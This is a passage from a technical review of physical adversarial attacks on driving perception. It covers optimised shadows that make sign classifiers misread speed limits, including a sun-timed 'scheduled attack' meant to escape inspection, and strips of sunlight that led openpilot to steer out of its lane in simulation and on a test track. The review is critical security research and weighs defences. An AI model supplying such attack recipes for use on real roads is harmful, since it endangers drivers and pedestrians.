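$x_{\text{adv}}$ is the picture with the shadow, and each $t$ is a random combination of changes in resolution, brightness, viewing angle and motion blur. The value of $k$ also varies at random, in case the attacker has measured it badly. Eykholt and colleagues used the same principle for their stickers. Zhong and colleagues average over ten altered copies and the original, so each triangle needs eleven queries instead of one.

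Even a shadow that causes an error from every view may fail against a system that takes a vote over frames, if the wrong answers differ. A targeted attack, which aims for one chosen wrong answer, would avoid this, but shadows give too little control for one. The shadow search adjusts six values, while a pixel-level attack on a 32 by 32 colour picture can adjust 3,072 separately. A shadow can hide part of a digit but cannot add a bright stroke to turn that digit into another.

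*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* used the same particle swarm method to search for shadows on Street View pictures of five US signs, and found each sign's outline automatically by edge detection. LISA-CNN misclassified all five, with scores of 78% to 94% for the wrong labels. It labelled three of them (a stop sign, a merge sign and a turn-right sign) as "pedestrian crossing". Five pictures are weak evidence, but the result would be consistent with a classifier that tends to choose the same few labels when part of the sign is dark.

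Zhong and colleagues found a compromise. They first search for a shadow that produces any wrong label $w$. Then they run the swarm again to make that label's average score as high as possible:

$$\max_{\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[f_w(t(x_{\text{adv}}))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{y} = w$$

The attacker does not choose the wrong answer but can make it consistent enough to win a majority vote, as in the outdoor test.

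### When the classifier returns only a label

The search depends on confidence scores, which a commercial system may not reveal. If the classifier outputs only the label "speed limit 25", the search can't tell a triangle that lowers that label's score from 0.99 to 0.51 from one that has no effect. The particles then have nothing to guide them until one happens to cause an error, so the search becomes random guessing. Random guessing would probably still work for very dark shadows on LISA-CNN, since the attack needed so few queries with them, but it would do worse with pale ones.

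If the model returns only a label, an attacker can roughly estimate the missing score by testing many slightly altered copies of each picture and counting how many get a wrong label. This multiplies the number of queries by the number of copies. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used this method in 2018 for attacks with pixel noise. Other label-only attacks start with a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually reduce the change. A shadow attack of this kind would start with a large dark triangle and make it smaller or paler.

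Newer networks do not reliably stop label-only attacks, at least those that use pixel noise. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) compares convolutional networks, the family that includes LISA-CNN, with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate each patch to the others. Attacks designed for convolutional networks worked less well on transformers, but an attack designed for transformers removed much of that advantage. The paper concludes that transformers are not always more robust.

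### When the attacker cannot query the model

An attacker who cannot query a car's classifier must find a shadow that fools another model and rely on it fooling the car's classifier too. Zhong and colleagues report no test of this. They searched for shadows and evaluated them on the same network, so their results do not show how often a shadow found on LISA-CNN would mislead a different classifier.

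*RFLA* has the closest comparable figures, for bright coloured shapes on 1,000 general photographs. Wang, Yao and colleagues found triangles that made one network, ResNeXt50, misclassify 97.2% of the pictures. Five other networks misclassified between 33.1% and 50.0% of the same altered pictures. With six-sided shapes, the rates were 99.5% for ResNeXt50 and 44.0% to 63.9% for the others.

Shadows could transfer better than the coloured patches in *RFLA*, because *RFLA* also chooses a colour and an opacity, which gives the search more freedom to exploit the peculiarities of one network. They could also transfer worse, because a coloured patch can cover more of the object than a shadow does. The rate was much higher in a small physical test. Shapes calculated for ResNet50 and cast with sunlight onto printed pictures misled that network and two others in 81.25% of 48 photographs each. The 48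 photographs showed only six different pictures, so this is weak evidence that light patterns transfer better in reality than on a screen.

Transfer results from one pair of networks also don't reliably predict results from another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) compares transfer attacks across several kinds of network and finds that many pairs of attacks change order in the ranking when the source or target model changes. A convincing test for shadows would therefore need several source and target networks, including some unlike the networks used in the search.

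### Later searches and newer models

Later attacks have mostly kept the black-box approach and changed the search method or the kind of mark. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for shadows on sequences of sign images. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack with fluorescent ink that stays hard to see until the attacker triggers it. This attack uses particle swarm optimisation because, as in the shadow attack, the coordinates are discrete and the attacker has no gradients.

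Tests on other classifiers suggest that a network's design affects how well it resists these attacks. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested specialised sign classifiers and general convolutional networks against simulated shadows, patches of light and obstructions, using GTSRB and a second sign dataset, PTSD. The attacks had high success rates overall. Networks with spatial transformers, which learn to shift, rotate or rescale a picture before classifying it, resisted best, especially when the attack changed the lighting. However, the networks only classified cropped signs, and the shadows were digital.

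There is much less evidence on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that most attacks with shadows and reflected light have targeted convolutional networks built for specific tasks such as sign recognition. Research on how lighting affects vision-language models had mostly used digital images. The paper tests these models with localised light in the physical world, but its results do not show how they would respond to a shadow chosen by the search described here.

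## Shadows on real signs, with a moving car and a moving sun

As a car approaches, a sign becomes larger and sharper in the camera's image, and the camera adjusts its exposure. The real shadow may also be paler than the simulated one or fall slightly to one side of where the attacker intended.

Zhong and colleagues relied on their averaged search and the second search for a consistent wrong label to keep the shadow effective under such changes.

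### Averaging over random changes

The averaging method is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it because ordinary adversarial images often stopped working after a small change of angle or lighting. They put such changes into the search itself:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

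Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. $\mathcal{T}$ is a range of random changes, such as rotation, rescaling and camera noise, and $t$ is one change drawn from it. The first term rewards pictures that get the wrong label on average over these changes. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the visible difference $d$.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on solid objects. In simulation, the classifier gave objects with altered surface patterns the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of random views on average. The team then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and recognised it in 2%. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and recognised it in 10%.

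The shadow attack does not aim for a particular wrong label, so Zhong and colleagues minimised the correct label's average score over the original photograph and its ten altered copies. Suppose one triangle lowers that score to 0.20 on the original but only to 0.70 on each copy, for an average of 7.20 / 11, or about 0.65. A second triangle lowers it to 0.40 on all eleven pictures, so its average is also 0.40. Averaging selects the second triangle, which is more likely to work from a moving car, whereas a search on the original photograph alone would select the first.

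Their search has no penalty for visible difference, because the triangle and the fixed darkness already limit what the shadow looks like. These limits also make it harder for the attack to work as conditions change. Athalye and colleagues observed that an adversarial example generally needs a larger alteration to survive a wider range of changes, and a shadow cannot be made darker than the light allows, whereas a printed pattern can use stronger colours.

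The random changes in the shadow search are all artificial. Eykholt and colleagues had criticised Athalye's group for this approach, arguing that artificial changes can miss subtle physical effects. Zhong and colleagues measured $k$ on the real sign, but their changes omit the bluish tint of outdoor shade, the soft edge of a real shadow and any error in its position on the sign.

Viewing angle is less of a problem for a shadow on a road sign than for a pattern on a three-dimensional object. The sign is flat and the shadow lies on its surface, so as the camera moves, the shadow shifts and tilts in the picture the same way the lettering does.

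### Settling on one wrong label

Lowering the correct label's average score across views does not control which wrong label appears. Suppose one shadow lowers that average to 0.20 and leaves three other labels with 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22. Small changes in the view could make the answer switch between those three. A second shadow leaves the correct label at 0.25 but gives one wrong label 0.65. The averaged search selects the first shadow because 0.20 is lower. Zhong and colleagues' second search, called prediction stabilisation, maximises the score of one wrong label, so it would select the second shadow.

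The difference matters for software that combines frames. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sign-recognition system for small in-car computers that stores recent labels and confidence scores for each sign it is following. If the most frequent label has a high enough average confidence, the system locks it and reports it in every later frame until there is enough contrary evidence to change it. The lock is meant to stop the label from flickering, for instance between two similar sign types when a sign is partly hidden.

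In a system that locks in labels, a shadow that produces a different error every few frames would probably never get a wrong label locked in, but one that produces a stable error could. The wrong label might then persist through several later frames that the classifier reads correctly. The lock could also protect the car if the system locks in the right label before the shadow takes effect. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

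An attacker targeting a speed limit sign needs the software to read the same wrong number each time. Attacks on other parts of driving software have a similar requirement, but the error may have to change steadily. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on one vehicle makes another car's software misjudge that vehicle's position. The misjudged position shifts from frame to frame as the viewing angle changes, so the software predicts a false path.

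### Tests in sunlight and by flashlight

For the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues shaded a US speed limit 25 sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed it with an approaching camera. Indoors, they placed four US speed limit signs in a dark stairwell, used a flashlight instead of the sun, and filmed each sign while walking up the stairs. The outdoor video has 220 frames, and each indoor video has 100.

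| Test | Sign | Most common wrong label | Frames misread | Frames with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | Speed limit 25 | Speed limit 35 | 100% | 95.91% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 25 | Speed limit 35 | 100% | 88% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 35 | 100% | 93% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 35 | Speed limit 30 | 95% | 71% |
| Indoors | Speed limit 45 | Signal ahead | 100% | 76% |

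The outdoor figure of 95.91% corresponds to 211 of the 220 frames, which were classified as "speed limit 35". The other nine were also misclassified, but with different labels. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a vote over frames would not stop the attack, and these counts support that conclusion. Sampling every tenth frame, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their own videos, would give 22 votes here. Even if the sample included all nine frames with other labels, "speed limit 35" would still win with 13 votes.

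The weakest result was for the speed limit 35 sign indoors. The classifier labeled it as 30 in 71 frames, gave some other wrong label in 24 and gave the correct label in 5. Those five frames would not change the result of a simple majority vote, but if they came first, a system that locks labels early might keep the correct one. Zhong and colleagues do not report where in the video they occurred.

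The consequences for a car would also vary. A car that misread a 25 mph sign as 35 could drive 10 miles per hour too fast, while one that misread 35 as 30 would drive slightly too slowly. A car that misread a 45 mph sign as "signal ahead" would miss the new speed limit and get a warning about traffic lights that may not exist.

### What the tests left out

The outdoor result comes from one video of one sign. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 220 misread frames are much closer to one successful trial than to 220. Counting the stairwell tests, the attack worked on all five signs. Even if those five were a random sample, an attack with a true success rate of about 55% would succeed on all five one time in twenty. They were not a random sample, because all five were black and white speed limit signs, most of which differ only in their digits. The physical tests included no stop signs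 or other coloured signs.

The outdoor test also had no reported controls. Eykholt and colleagues had filmed a clean sign for comparison, but Zhong and colleagues do not report a video of their sign without the shadow. The classifier was unlikely to misread that sign, given its high accuracy on clean photographs. More importantly, they report no video of the sign with an ordinary shadow of similar size and darkness, so the test cannot separate the effect of the searched shape from that of shade in general. An ordinary shadow might have worked too, since many different triangles did in the digital tests.

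Finally, the tests did not include a sign detector. Zhong and colleagues drew a box around the sign by hand in every outdoor frame, then cropped and resized the picture for the classifier. Hand-drawn boxes keep the sign and its shadow in nearly the same place in every crop, while a detector's boxes would vary more. As with the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the classifier might still make frequent errors with looser cropping but give the same wrong label less often, which would weaken the stability that the second search is meant to produce.

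*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes physical attacks on detectors as much more challenging than attacks on classifiers. In a two-stage system, a shadow attack on the classifier works only if the detector finds the sign first. If the shadow hid the sign from the detector, the car would miss the speed limit altogether, which is a different error from the one in the tests.

The Street View attack in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* used digital shadows, so it does not fill these gaps.

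### How the sun moves the shadow

Outdoors, the shadow of a fixed object also moves across a sign, because the sun crosses the sky at roughly a quarter of a degree per minute. Zhong and colleagues suggested that an attacker could exploit this movement in a "scheduled attack". The shadow would be harmless for most of the day and cause errors only at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour, so an inspector who checked the sign ten minutes later would find nothing wrong.

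They tested the idea only in simulation, on pictures of eight German speed limit signs. They calculated the sun's height and compass direction from the time of day, latitude and longitude, then used these to calculate the shadow's position on the sign. The simulated signs faced south at a latitude of 45 degrees, and the attack was scheduled for 8:30 in the morning. For each sign, they generated a picture for every second from 8:25 to 8:35 and recorded the classifier's output.

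The attack worked on all eight signs around the scheduled time. It lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes, depending on the sign. Zhong and colleagues give exact times for one speed limit 30 sign:

| Time | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| Before 8:28:07 | Speed limit 30 (correct) |
| 8:28:07 to 8:30:06 | Speed limit 80 |
| 8:30:07 to 8:30:52 | Speed limit 20 |
| After 8:30:52 | Speed limit 30 (correct) |

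The errors lasted for 2 minutes and 45 seconds. A car that needed seven seconds to pass the sign would usually misread it the same way throughout, but the wrong label depended on when the car arrived. For the first two minutes, the error would tend to make a car drive far too fast for the 30 km/h zone. For the remaining 46 seconds, it would make the car drive too slowly. The search had stabilised the label "speed limit 80" against changes in the camera's view, but that label disappeared just six seconds after the scheduled time.

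A rough calculation shows how little the shadow could move before the attack failed. In the simulation, the object casting the shadow was one metre in front of the sign. Zhong and colleagues do not give a date, but at an equinox the shadow would drift sideways by about 1.7 centimetres per minute at 8:30, or about 4.6 centimetres in 2 minutes and 45 seconds. If the sign is 60 centimetres wide and fills a crop 32 pixels across, that is between two and three pixels. On a sign where the attack lasted 40 seconds, the shadow would move about 1 centimetre, or roughly half a pixel. These figures depend heavily on the season, since the drift would be several times faster in midsummer, when the sun at 8:30 barely reaches a south-facing sign.

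Zhong and colleagues expected the attack to recur at the same time on later days if the weather did not change much. This is optimistic near an equinox, when the sun's height at a given time changes noticeably from day to day. In the same arrangement, that change would move the 8:30 shadow by about 3 centimetres per day. After two days, the shadow would have shifted more than it did during the entire period of errors in the example. The daily change is much smaller near midsummer and midwinter.

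The simulation also assumed a clear sky and a constant $k$. A passing cloud can make the shadow too faint to work, and the attacker cannot control the sun's position. The same limits apply to other attacks that shape sunlight with a fixed object, including the bright strips on the road surface in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*.

### Attacking a whole approach

The physical tests used few signs, with one video of each. GTSRB has many more series of photographs, each showing one physical sign as a car drives towards it. In 2025, MohajerAnsari and colleagues used these to search for a single shadow that misleads a classifier throughout a series of 30 pictures. They trained their classifier on 85% of the 1,306 series and attacked the remaining 196 or so. The classifier correctly classified 97.3% of the unaltered pictures in those remaining series.

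Instead of the particle swarm, they used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. A candidate consists of the corners of a triangle or a four-sided shape, together with an opacity. The search has five steps:

1. Create a population of random shadows.
2. Draw each shadow on all 30 pictures, enlarging it from one picture to the next, and classify the results.
3. Stop if any shadow causes errors in at least a set number of pictures.
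4. Otherwise, keep the better half of the population.
5. Create new shadows by combining features of the survivors and changing them slightly at random, then return to step 2.

The shadow's shape and opacity stay the same throughout a series, but the search can set the opacity freely for each sign. An attacker outdoors has to accept the darkness that the sun and sky produce.

The search ranks the candidates by the classifier's scores and by a second measure based on attention. This measure comes from a separate network, a vision transformer pre-trained with a method called DINO, and uses a map of how much weight the transformer gives each part of a picture. For every picture in the series, the search compares the map with and without the shadow, and favours shadows that change it more. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe this as disrupting the model's focus, but the map belongs to the transformer,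 and the attack's target is a convolutional classifier. The map shows which parts of the sign the transformer relies on, so the attack works better if the classifier relies on similar parts.

### A formula that does not match its description

The aim in words is clear. A good shadow should lower the classifier's score for the correct label and change the attention map as much as possible. The published formula combines the two measures as

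$$L = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\left[L_{\text{cls}}(t) - \lambda L_{\text{attn}}(t)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ concerns the classifier, $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the change in the attention map, and $\lambda$ sets how much attention counts. The search keeps the shadows with the lowest $L$. The minus sign is right for the attention term, because a larger change lowers $L$.

The classifier term seems to have the wrong sign. While the classifier still labels a picture correctly, $L_{\text{cls}}$ equals one minus the correct label's score. A shadow that lowers that score from 0.95 to 0.55 brings the attack closer to success, but it raises $L_{\text{cls}}$ from 0.05 to 0.45, so the search would rank the shadow as worse and tend to discard it. The published algorithm also keeps the lowest values, and it uses the one-minus-score formula for every picture.

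The mistake may be only in the published formula, and the code may use the correct sign. But if the code follows the formula, the experiments without the attention term used a search that favoured harmless shadows and found harmful ones largely by chance. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit of attention.

### Counting a series as fooled

MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier misreads at least $\tau$ of the 30 pictures:

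$$\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_t \neq y_{\text{true}}] \geq \tau$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The sequence-level attack success rate is the percentage of series that meet this condition. The table lists this rate for three values of $\tau$, with and without the attention term.

| Pictures that must be wrong | Triangle, no attention | Triangle, with attention | Four-sided, no attention | Four-sided, with attention |
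|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 of 30 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

The full attack therefore fooled between 52.3% and 87.5% of the series, depending on the shape and the threshold. The 87.5% figure comes from the loosest of the three thresholds, which allows the classifier to read 13 of the 30 pictures correctly, although MohajerAnsari and colleagues present it as a result under strict criteria. With triangles, nearly a third of the series met the loosest threshold but not the strictest, so it is evidently much easier to find a shadow that works for most of an approach than one that works for almost all of it.

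These rates are more informative than success on isolated photographs, but they do not show how often a vote would fail, because the wrong labels may differ from one another. Suppose the classifier labels 13 pictures correctly and gives the other 17 three different wrong labels, in groups of 6, 6 and 5. The series counts as fooled at the lowest threshold, yet the correct label wins the vote. Zhong and colleagues' stability figure measures the share of frames with the same wrong label, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no equivalent.

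They also describe the shadows found with the attention term as less conspicuous. In their example of a speed limit 50 sign, the shadow found without the attention term darkens almost half the sign, including the whole digit 5, while the one found with it is smaller and leaves most of the digit visible. They report that attention-guided shadows also changed the pixels less on average, but did not ask people whether they noticed either kind.

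The series consist of real photographs taken from a moving car, but the shadows are digital and the crops come from the dataset's bounding boxes. The experiment covers far more signs than the 2022 videos but does not repeat their physical test.

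## Strips of sunlight mistaken for lane markings

A shadow can only darken a sign, but an object with gaps can also leave bright strips of sunlight inside its shadow on a road. Road paint is also a bright strip on a darker surface, so a lane detector, a model that finds lane markings in a camera frame, can mistake the sunlight for paint.

MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024) turned this error into an attack in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, and named the strips negative shadows. Mohajer Ansari, Salarpour and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2026, with new experiments and some different results.

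The attack targets automated lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that steers the car along the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. A false lane line could cause the car to steer into oncoming traffic, a more serious error than the change in speed that a misread speed limit sign may cause.

Earlier attacks on lane centring mostly involved marking the road. Researchers had painted black lines on it, laid down a printed patch that looked like dirt, and misled Tesla's Autopilot with added markings. A negative shadow leaves nothing on the road. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues consider the attack a legal grey area because the occluder stands on private land, but deliberately steering cars into a collision would probably be a crime even from private land.

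Ordinary shadows already make lane detectors less accurate. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of 94 simulated road scenes, measures how misleading features of the surroundings affect these detectors. Accuracy fell by 5.37% on average, and shadows caused the largest drop, 7.39%.

### Drawing and scoring a strip

Four numbers describe a strip: its width, its length along the road, its sideways distance from a real lane marking, and its angle to that marking. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues search for effective combinations with a genetic algorithm, as in the attack on sequences of sign pictures:

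1. Create a set of random strips, within limits that keep each one inside a single lane.
2. Draw each strip on a picture of the road from above. Convert the picture to LAB and add 25 to the lightness of every pixel in the strip, leaving the colour channels alone.
3. Warp the picture to show the road as the car's camera would see it.
4. Run three lane detectors on the result and score the strip.
5. Create new strips from the better half and return to step 2.

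They chose the offset of 25 to match the average difference in lightness between sunlit and shaded areas. This offset agrees fairly well with the shadow coefficient Zhong and colleagues measured. At $k = 0.43$, a surface with a lightness of about 44 in the sun, a plausible value for worn asphalt, loses 25 points in the shade.

The score has two parts. The first is the share of the strip that a detector marks as lane line:

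$$\gamma_i = \frac{|\mathcal{P} \cap M_i|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pixels in the strip, as the camera sees it, and $M_i$ is the set of pixels that detector $i$ marks as lane line. The second part, $\delta_i$, is 1 if the detector accepts the strip as a lane line and 0 if it does not. The fitness of a strip gives equal weight to the averages of the two parts over the three detectors:

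$$f = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \gamma_3}{3} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3}{3}$$

Suppose one strip fools two detectors, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.6, and has no effect on the third. Its fitness is 0.25 + 0.33, or about 0.58. A second strip overlaps only 0.4 with each detector's output but fools all three, so its fitness is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. The search ranks the second strip higher, which is sensible for an attacker who does not know what software the next car will run.

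Of the three detectors, *CLRerNet* (Honda and Uchida, 2023) represents each lane line as a series of horizontal positions, one for each of a fixed set of rows in the picture. The other two classify each pixel as part of a lane line or not. *HybridNets* (Dat, Bao and Hung, 2022) also finds vehicles and the drivable part of the road. *TwinLiteNet* (Che, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) has only 0.4 million parameters and is designed for cars with little computing power.

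### Which strips worked

All three detectors mistook strips of sunlight for lane markings when the strips were about as wide as real markings, nearly parallel to them and more than 10 metres long. CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet made this error at many positions across the lane, while HybridNets made it mostly when the strips were very close to the centre line or the curb.

To find out which properties mattered, Mohajer Ansari and colleagues started from a strip 12 centimetres wide and 30 metres long that had fooled all three detectors. They varied one property at a time, using about 100 strips for each setting, and repeated this at six lightness offsets from 5 to 30.

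The strips' length and width mattered most. Strips of 10 or 20 metres became less effective at the lowest offsets, while strips of 30 or 40 metres still worked at most of them. Strips 8 or 12 centimetres wide often failed when contrast was low, and strips 15 or 20 centimetres wide worked better. Changes in angle or sideways distance had little effect, but the test covered only angles up to 12 degrees and distances up to 20 centimetres. Position does matter over a wider range, at least for HybridNets.

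Real sunlight would change the width and brightness of a strip, because the blur at a shadow's edge grows with the distance from the occluder. At 40 metres, the blur is about 37 centimetres wide, three times the width of the 12-centimetre strip. By a rough calculation, the brightest part of that strip would receive about 40% of the sun's direct light. The search draws strips with sharp edges and uniform brightness, so it probably overstates how well narrow strips would work at long range.

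### Openpilot in simulation

A false line in a detector's output may not change where a car goes, so Mohajer Ansari and colleagues connected version 0.9.5 of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, to the driving simulator CARLA. They had not used openpilot in the search for strips, so this tested whether the attack transfers to software the attacker has not queried.

The simulations covered three situations. In the first, the car should have turned left at a junction, but the strips made the lane appear to go straight on. In the second, the strips led the car into the oncoming lane, where it hit another vehicle. In the third, they led it over the right edge of the road and into a bus stop.

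A single strip was not enough to mislead the car for long in any of the tests. Openpilot accepted the strip as a line, but the car soon went back to following the real markings or the curb. When the team added a second strip parallel to the first, the car treated the space between them as its lane.

The team tried strips of 25, 30 and 35 metres at five speeds from 10 to 60 miles per hour. Longer strips worked more often, and the average success rate at 35 metres was 93.33%. With three situations at five speeds, this corresponds to 14 successes in 15 combinations. The results table marks each combination only as a success or a failure, so it doesn't show how reliably any one of them would work if repeated. The rates of "up to 100%" in the abstract refer to specific scenarios.

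Speed also affects whether the driver can intervene in time. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues note that drivers using lane centring may take more than 2.5 seconds on average to react. A car covers 35 metres in 7.8 seconds at 10 miles per hour, but in 1.3 seconds at 60. At low speed, a driver who felt the car start to drift would often have time to correct it.

The team attributes the crashes to openpilot mistaking the two strips for the left and right edges of a lane. That fits how the car behaved, but openpilot had not steered by detected lane lines since 2022. Its network learned from recordings of human drivers to predict a path directly from the camera image, and it outputs lane lines separately. The strips must therefore have changed the predicted path as well. If so, the attack may also work on cars that do not steer by detected lane lines.

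The software has changed since version 0.9.5. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*, version 0.9.6 made steering completely end-to-end, with the network itself predicting how sharply the car should turn. Version 0.9.7 fed each prediction back into the network, which made the steering smoother. Either change could make the strips more or less effective, so the simulated success rates apply only to the version tested.

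### A model road and a full-size car

The first physical test used a model road 45 centimetres wide and 165 centimetres long, with a lamp in place of the sun. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues moved a comma 3X, the camera and computer unit that runs openpilot, along the road. It first detected the painted lines correctly. Further on, it mistook the right-hand strip of light for a line, then the left-hand one, and finally placed the lane between the two strips.

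They repeated the run with strips of different brightness, some as dim as about 40 lux. The brighter the strips, the sooner openpilot mistook them for lane lines. This fits the results on digital pictures, where low contrast also weakened the attack.

Because the team moved the device by hand, the test measured what openpilot detected and not where it would have steered. The model road was also distorted. It represented a road 3.6 metres wide and 50 metres long, with widths shrunk by a factor of 8 and lengths by a factor of 30. Its painted dashes were about five times as long as they were wide, compared with nearly twenty times on the real road. Openpilot's training data probably contained no markings this stubby, which may have made the continuous strips look more like lane lines by comparison.

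The team also tested a full-size car fitted with a comma 3X on a private site with standard lane dimensions. The strips caused the car to steer out of its lane. This is the most direct evidence that the attack can affect a real vehicle, though safety concerns and the need for permission limited the experiment, which the paper's conclusion calls "real-world-inspired". The test shows that the effect can occur at full scale under controlled conditions, but not how often it would occur on a public road.

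### Whether people notice the strips

Lane centring requires a driver who watches the road, so the attack depends on the driver not reacting. Zhong and colleagues only assumed that people would overlook a shadow on a sign. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues tested 60 licensed drivers to see whether they would overlook strips of sunlight on a road.

The participants watched videos of simulated drives and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They believed the study was about driving in different weather. Some videos contained the strips, and matching control videos did not.

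| Video | Viewers who raised no alert |
|---|---|
| Strips, wet road | 85% |
| Strips, clear day | 80% |
| No strips, clear day | 86% |

On a clear day, 20% of viewers reacted to the video with the strips and 14% reacted to the one without them. If all 60 people watched both videos, that is about 12 people compared with 8. The 80% figure alone would be weak evidence that the strips are hard to notice, because viewers who rarely press the key will miss almost anything. But compared with the control video, the strips produced few alerts beyond the usual false alarms.

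With so few viewers, the difference of six percentage points could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true difference of 15 points. The researchers counted alerts in the attack videos only while the strips were visible, but in the control video they counted an alert at any time. The longer period gave viewers more chances to raise a false alarm, so the gap between the two rates would probably be larger over equal periods.

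A viewer who did not press the key may still have seen the strips without considering them abnormal, since patches of sunlight are common on roads. The result for an attacker is the same either way, as long as the driver does not take over.

The study provides less evidence about what drivers would do in a moving car. The simulated cars travelled at only 5 to 6 miles per hour on empty roads, so viewers had far more time to look than a driver normally has. But they had no steering wheel and nothing at stake. CARLA's own autopilot drove the car in the videos, so the viewers probably did not see a car follow the strips. Real drivers could ignore the strips and still take over when they felt the car drift towards the oncoming lane.

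The participants were also mostly young, with 88% under 28. The first version of the paper gives an average of 83.6% for missed strips, which matches neither the revised figures nor their average.

### Is shadow removal responsible?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues attribute the attack's success to shadow removal, which they called a "universally adopted pre-processing step" in 2024. In their account, lane detectors first remove shadows from the image. This would erase a dark shape that imitated a lane line but leave a bright strip inside a shadow, which the detector would mistake for paint.

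The published descriptions of the three detectors include no shadow-removal step. Honda and Uchida state that CLRerNet only crops and resizes the picture when in use. Dat and colleagues resize the picture and, during training, also make random changes such as rotating it and shifting its colours. Che and colleagues resize it too, and refer to an earlier paper for the rest of their preparation. litert-community's *TwinLiteNet LiteRT*, a version of the same trained network for phones, takes ordinary RGB values divided by 255, according to its description. One version of the attack paper nevertheless cites the CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet papers as examples of detectors that remove shadows.

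The explanation also has a logical problem. In the Retinex equation, a shadow reduces the light on a surface but does not change the surface itself, so a perfect shadow remover would brighten the shaded road until it matched the sunlit strips, and the strips would vanish. Shadow removal could help the attacker only if it worked badly, for instance by leaving traces around the edges of the strips.

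Mohajer Ansari and colleagues support their account with research on "intensity bias", a network's tendency to rely too much on brightness when detecting shadows. This bias might lead a network to misclassify a white object in the shade as sunlit. But a negative shadow really is sunlit, so classifying it as sunlit is correct.

A simpler explanation is that the strips look like paint. They are bright, straight, narrow and nearly parallel to the lane, and a network trained on pictures of lane markings has presumably learned to detect those properties. An experiment in the revised paper supports this. The team tried 2,000 strips at the highest lightness offset. For each strip that worked, they reduced the contrast inside it and ran the detector again. As a control, they made the same adjustment to a similarly sized patch of road elsewhere.

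| Detector | Strips that worked, of 2,000 | False line gone after adjusting the strip | False line gone after adjusting another patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinLiteNet | 403 | 99.3% | 18.1% |
| HybridNets | 211 | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| CLRerNet | 263 | 84.4% | 1.5% |

The false lines nearly always disappeared when the contrast did, so contrast is a major cause. CLRerNet still detected a false line in about 41 of its 263 cases, perhaps because some contrast remained. Even at the highest offset (first column), only 11% to 20% of strips produced a false line, depending on the detector, so brightness is not enough without the right shape and position.

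Mohajer Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment does not isolate shadow removal as the cause. A more decisive test would place strips with the same contrast on a shaded road and on a sunlit one. Their search may already have come close to testing the sunlit case, because its published steps brighten the strip without darkening the road around it. Unless the original pictures showed shaded roads, the detectors mistook bright lines for lane markings with no shadow present. The added markings that misled Tesla's Autopilot did not depend on a shadow either.

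Outdoors, the shadow is still physically necessary because a gap in an occluder cannot make a strip of road brighter than ordinary sunlit asphalt. The strip stands out only if the road around it is shaded.

### Defences tried on the strips

If the strips fool detectors because they resemble paint, cleaning up the image should not help much. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues tested this on frames in which a strip had already fooled a detector. They altered each frame, ran the detector again and counted how often the false line disappeared. They also tried tracking lane lines from frame to frame.

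| Defence | Successful strips stopped |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise | Close to 0% |
| Median blur | Close to 0% |
| Reducing colour depth to 4 or 5 bits per channel | About 10% to 18% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 or higher | Usually under 25% |
| JPEG compression, quality 1 | 39% to 45% |
| Tracking lanes over time | 58.5% to 68.0% |

Noise and blur can disrupt attacks that depend on tiny changes to individual pixels. A strip of sunlight covers many pixels and differs strongly from its surroundings, so it remains after either one. More than half the strips still worked after JPEG compression at quality 1, which discards most of the detail in the picture. The team expects that such heavy compression would also harm normal lane keeping.

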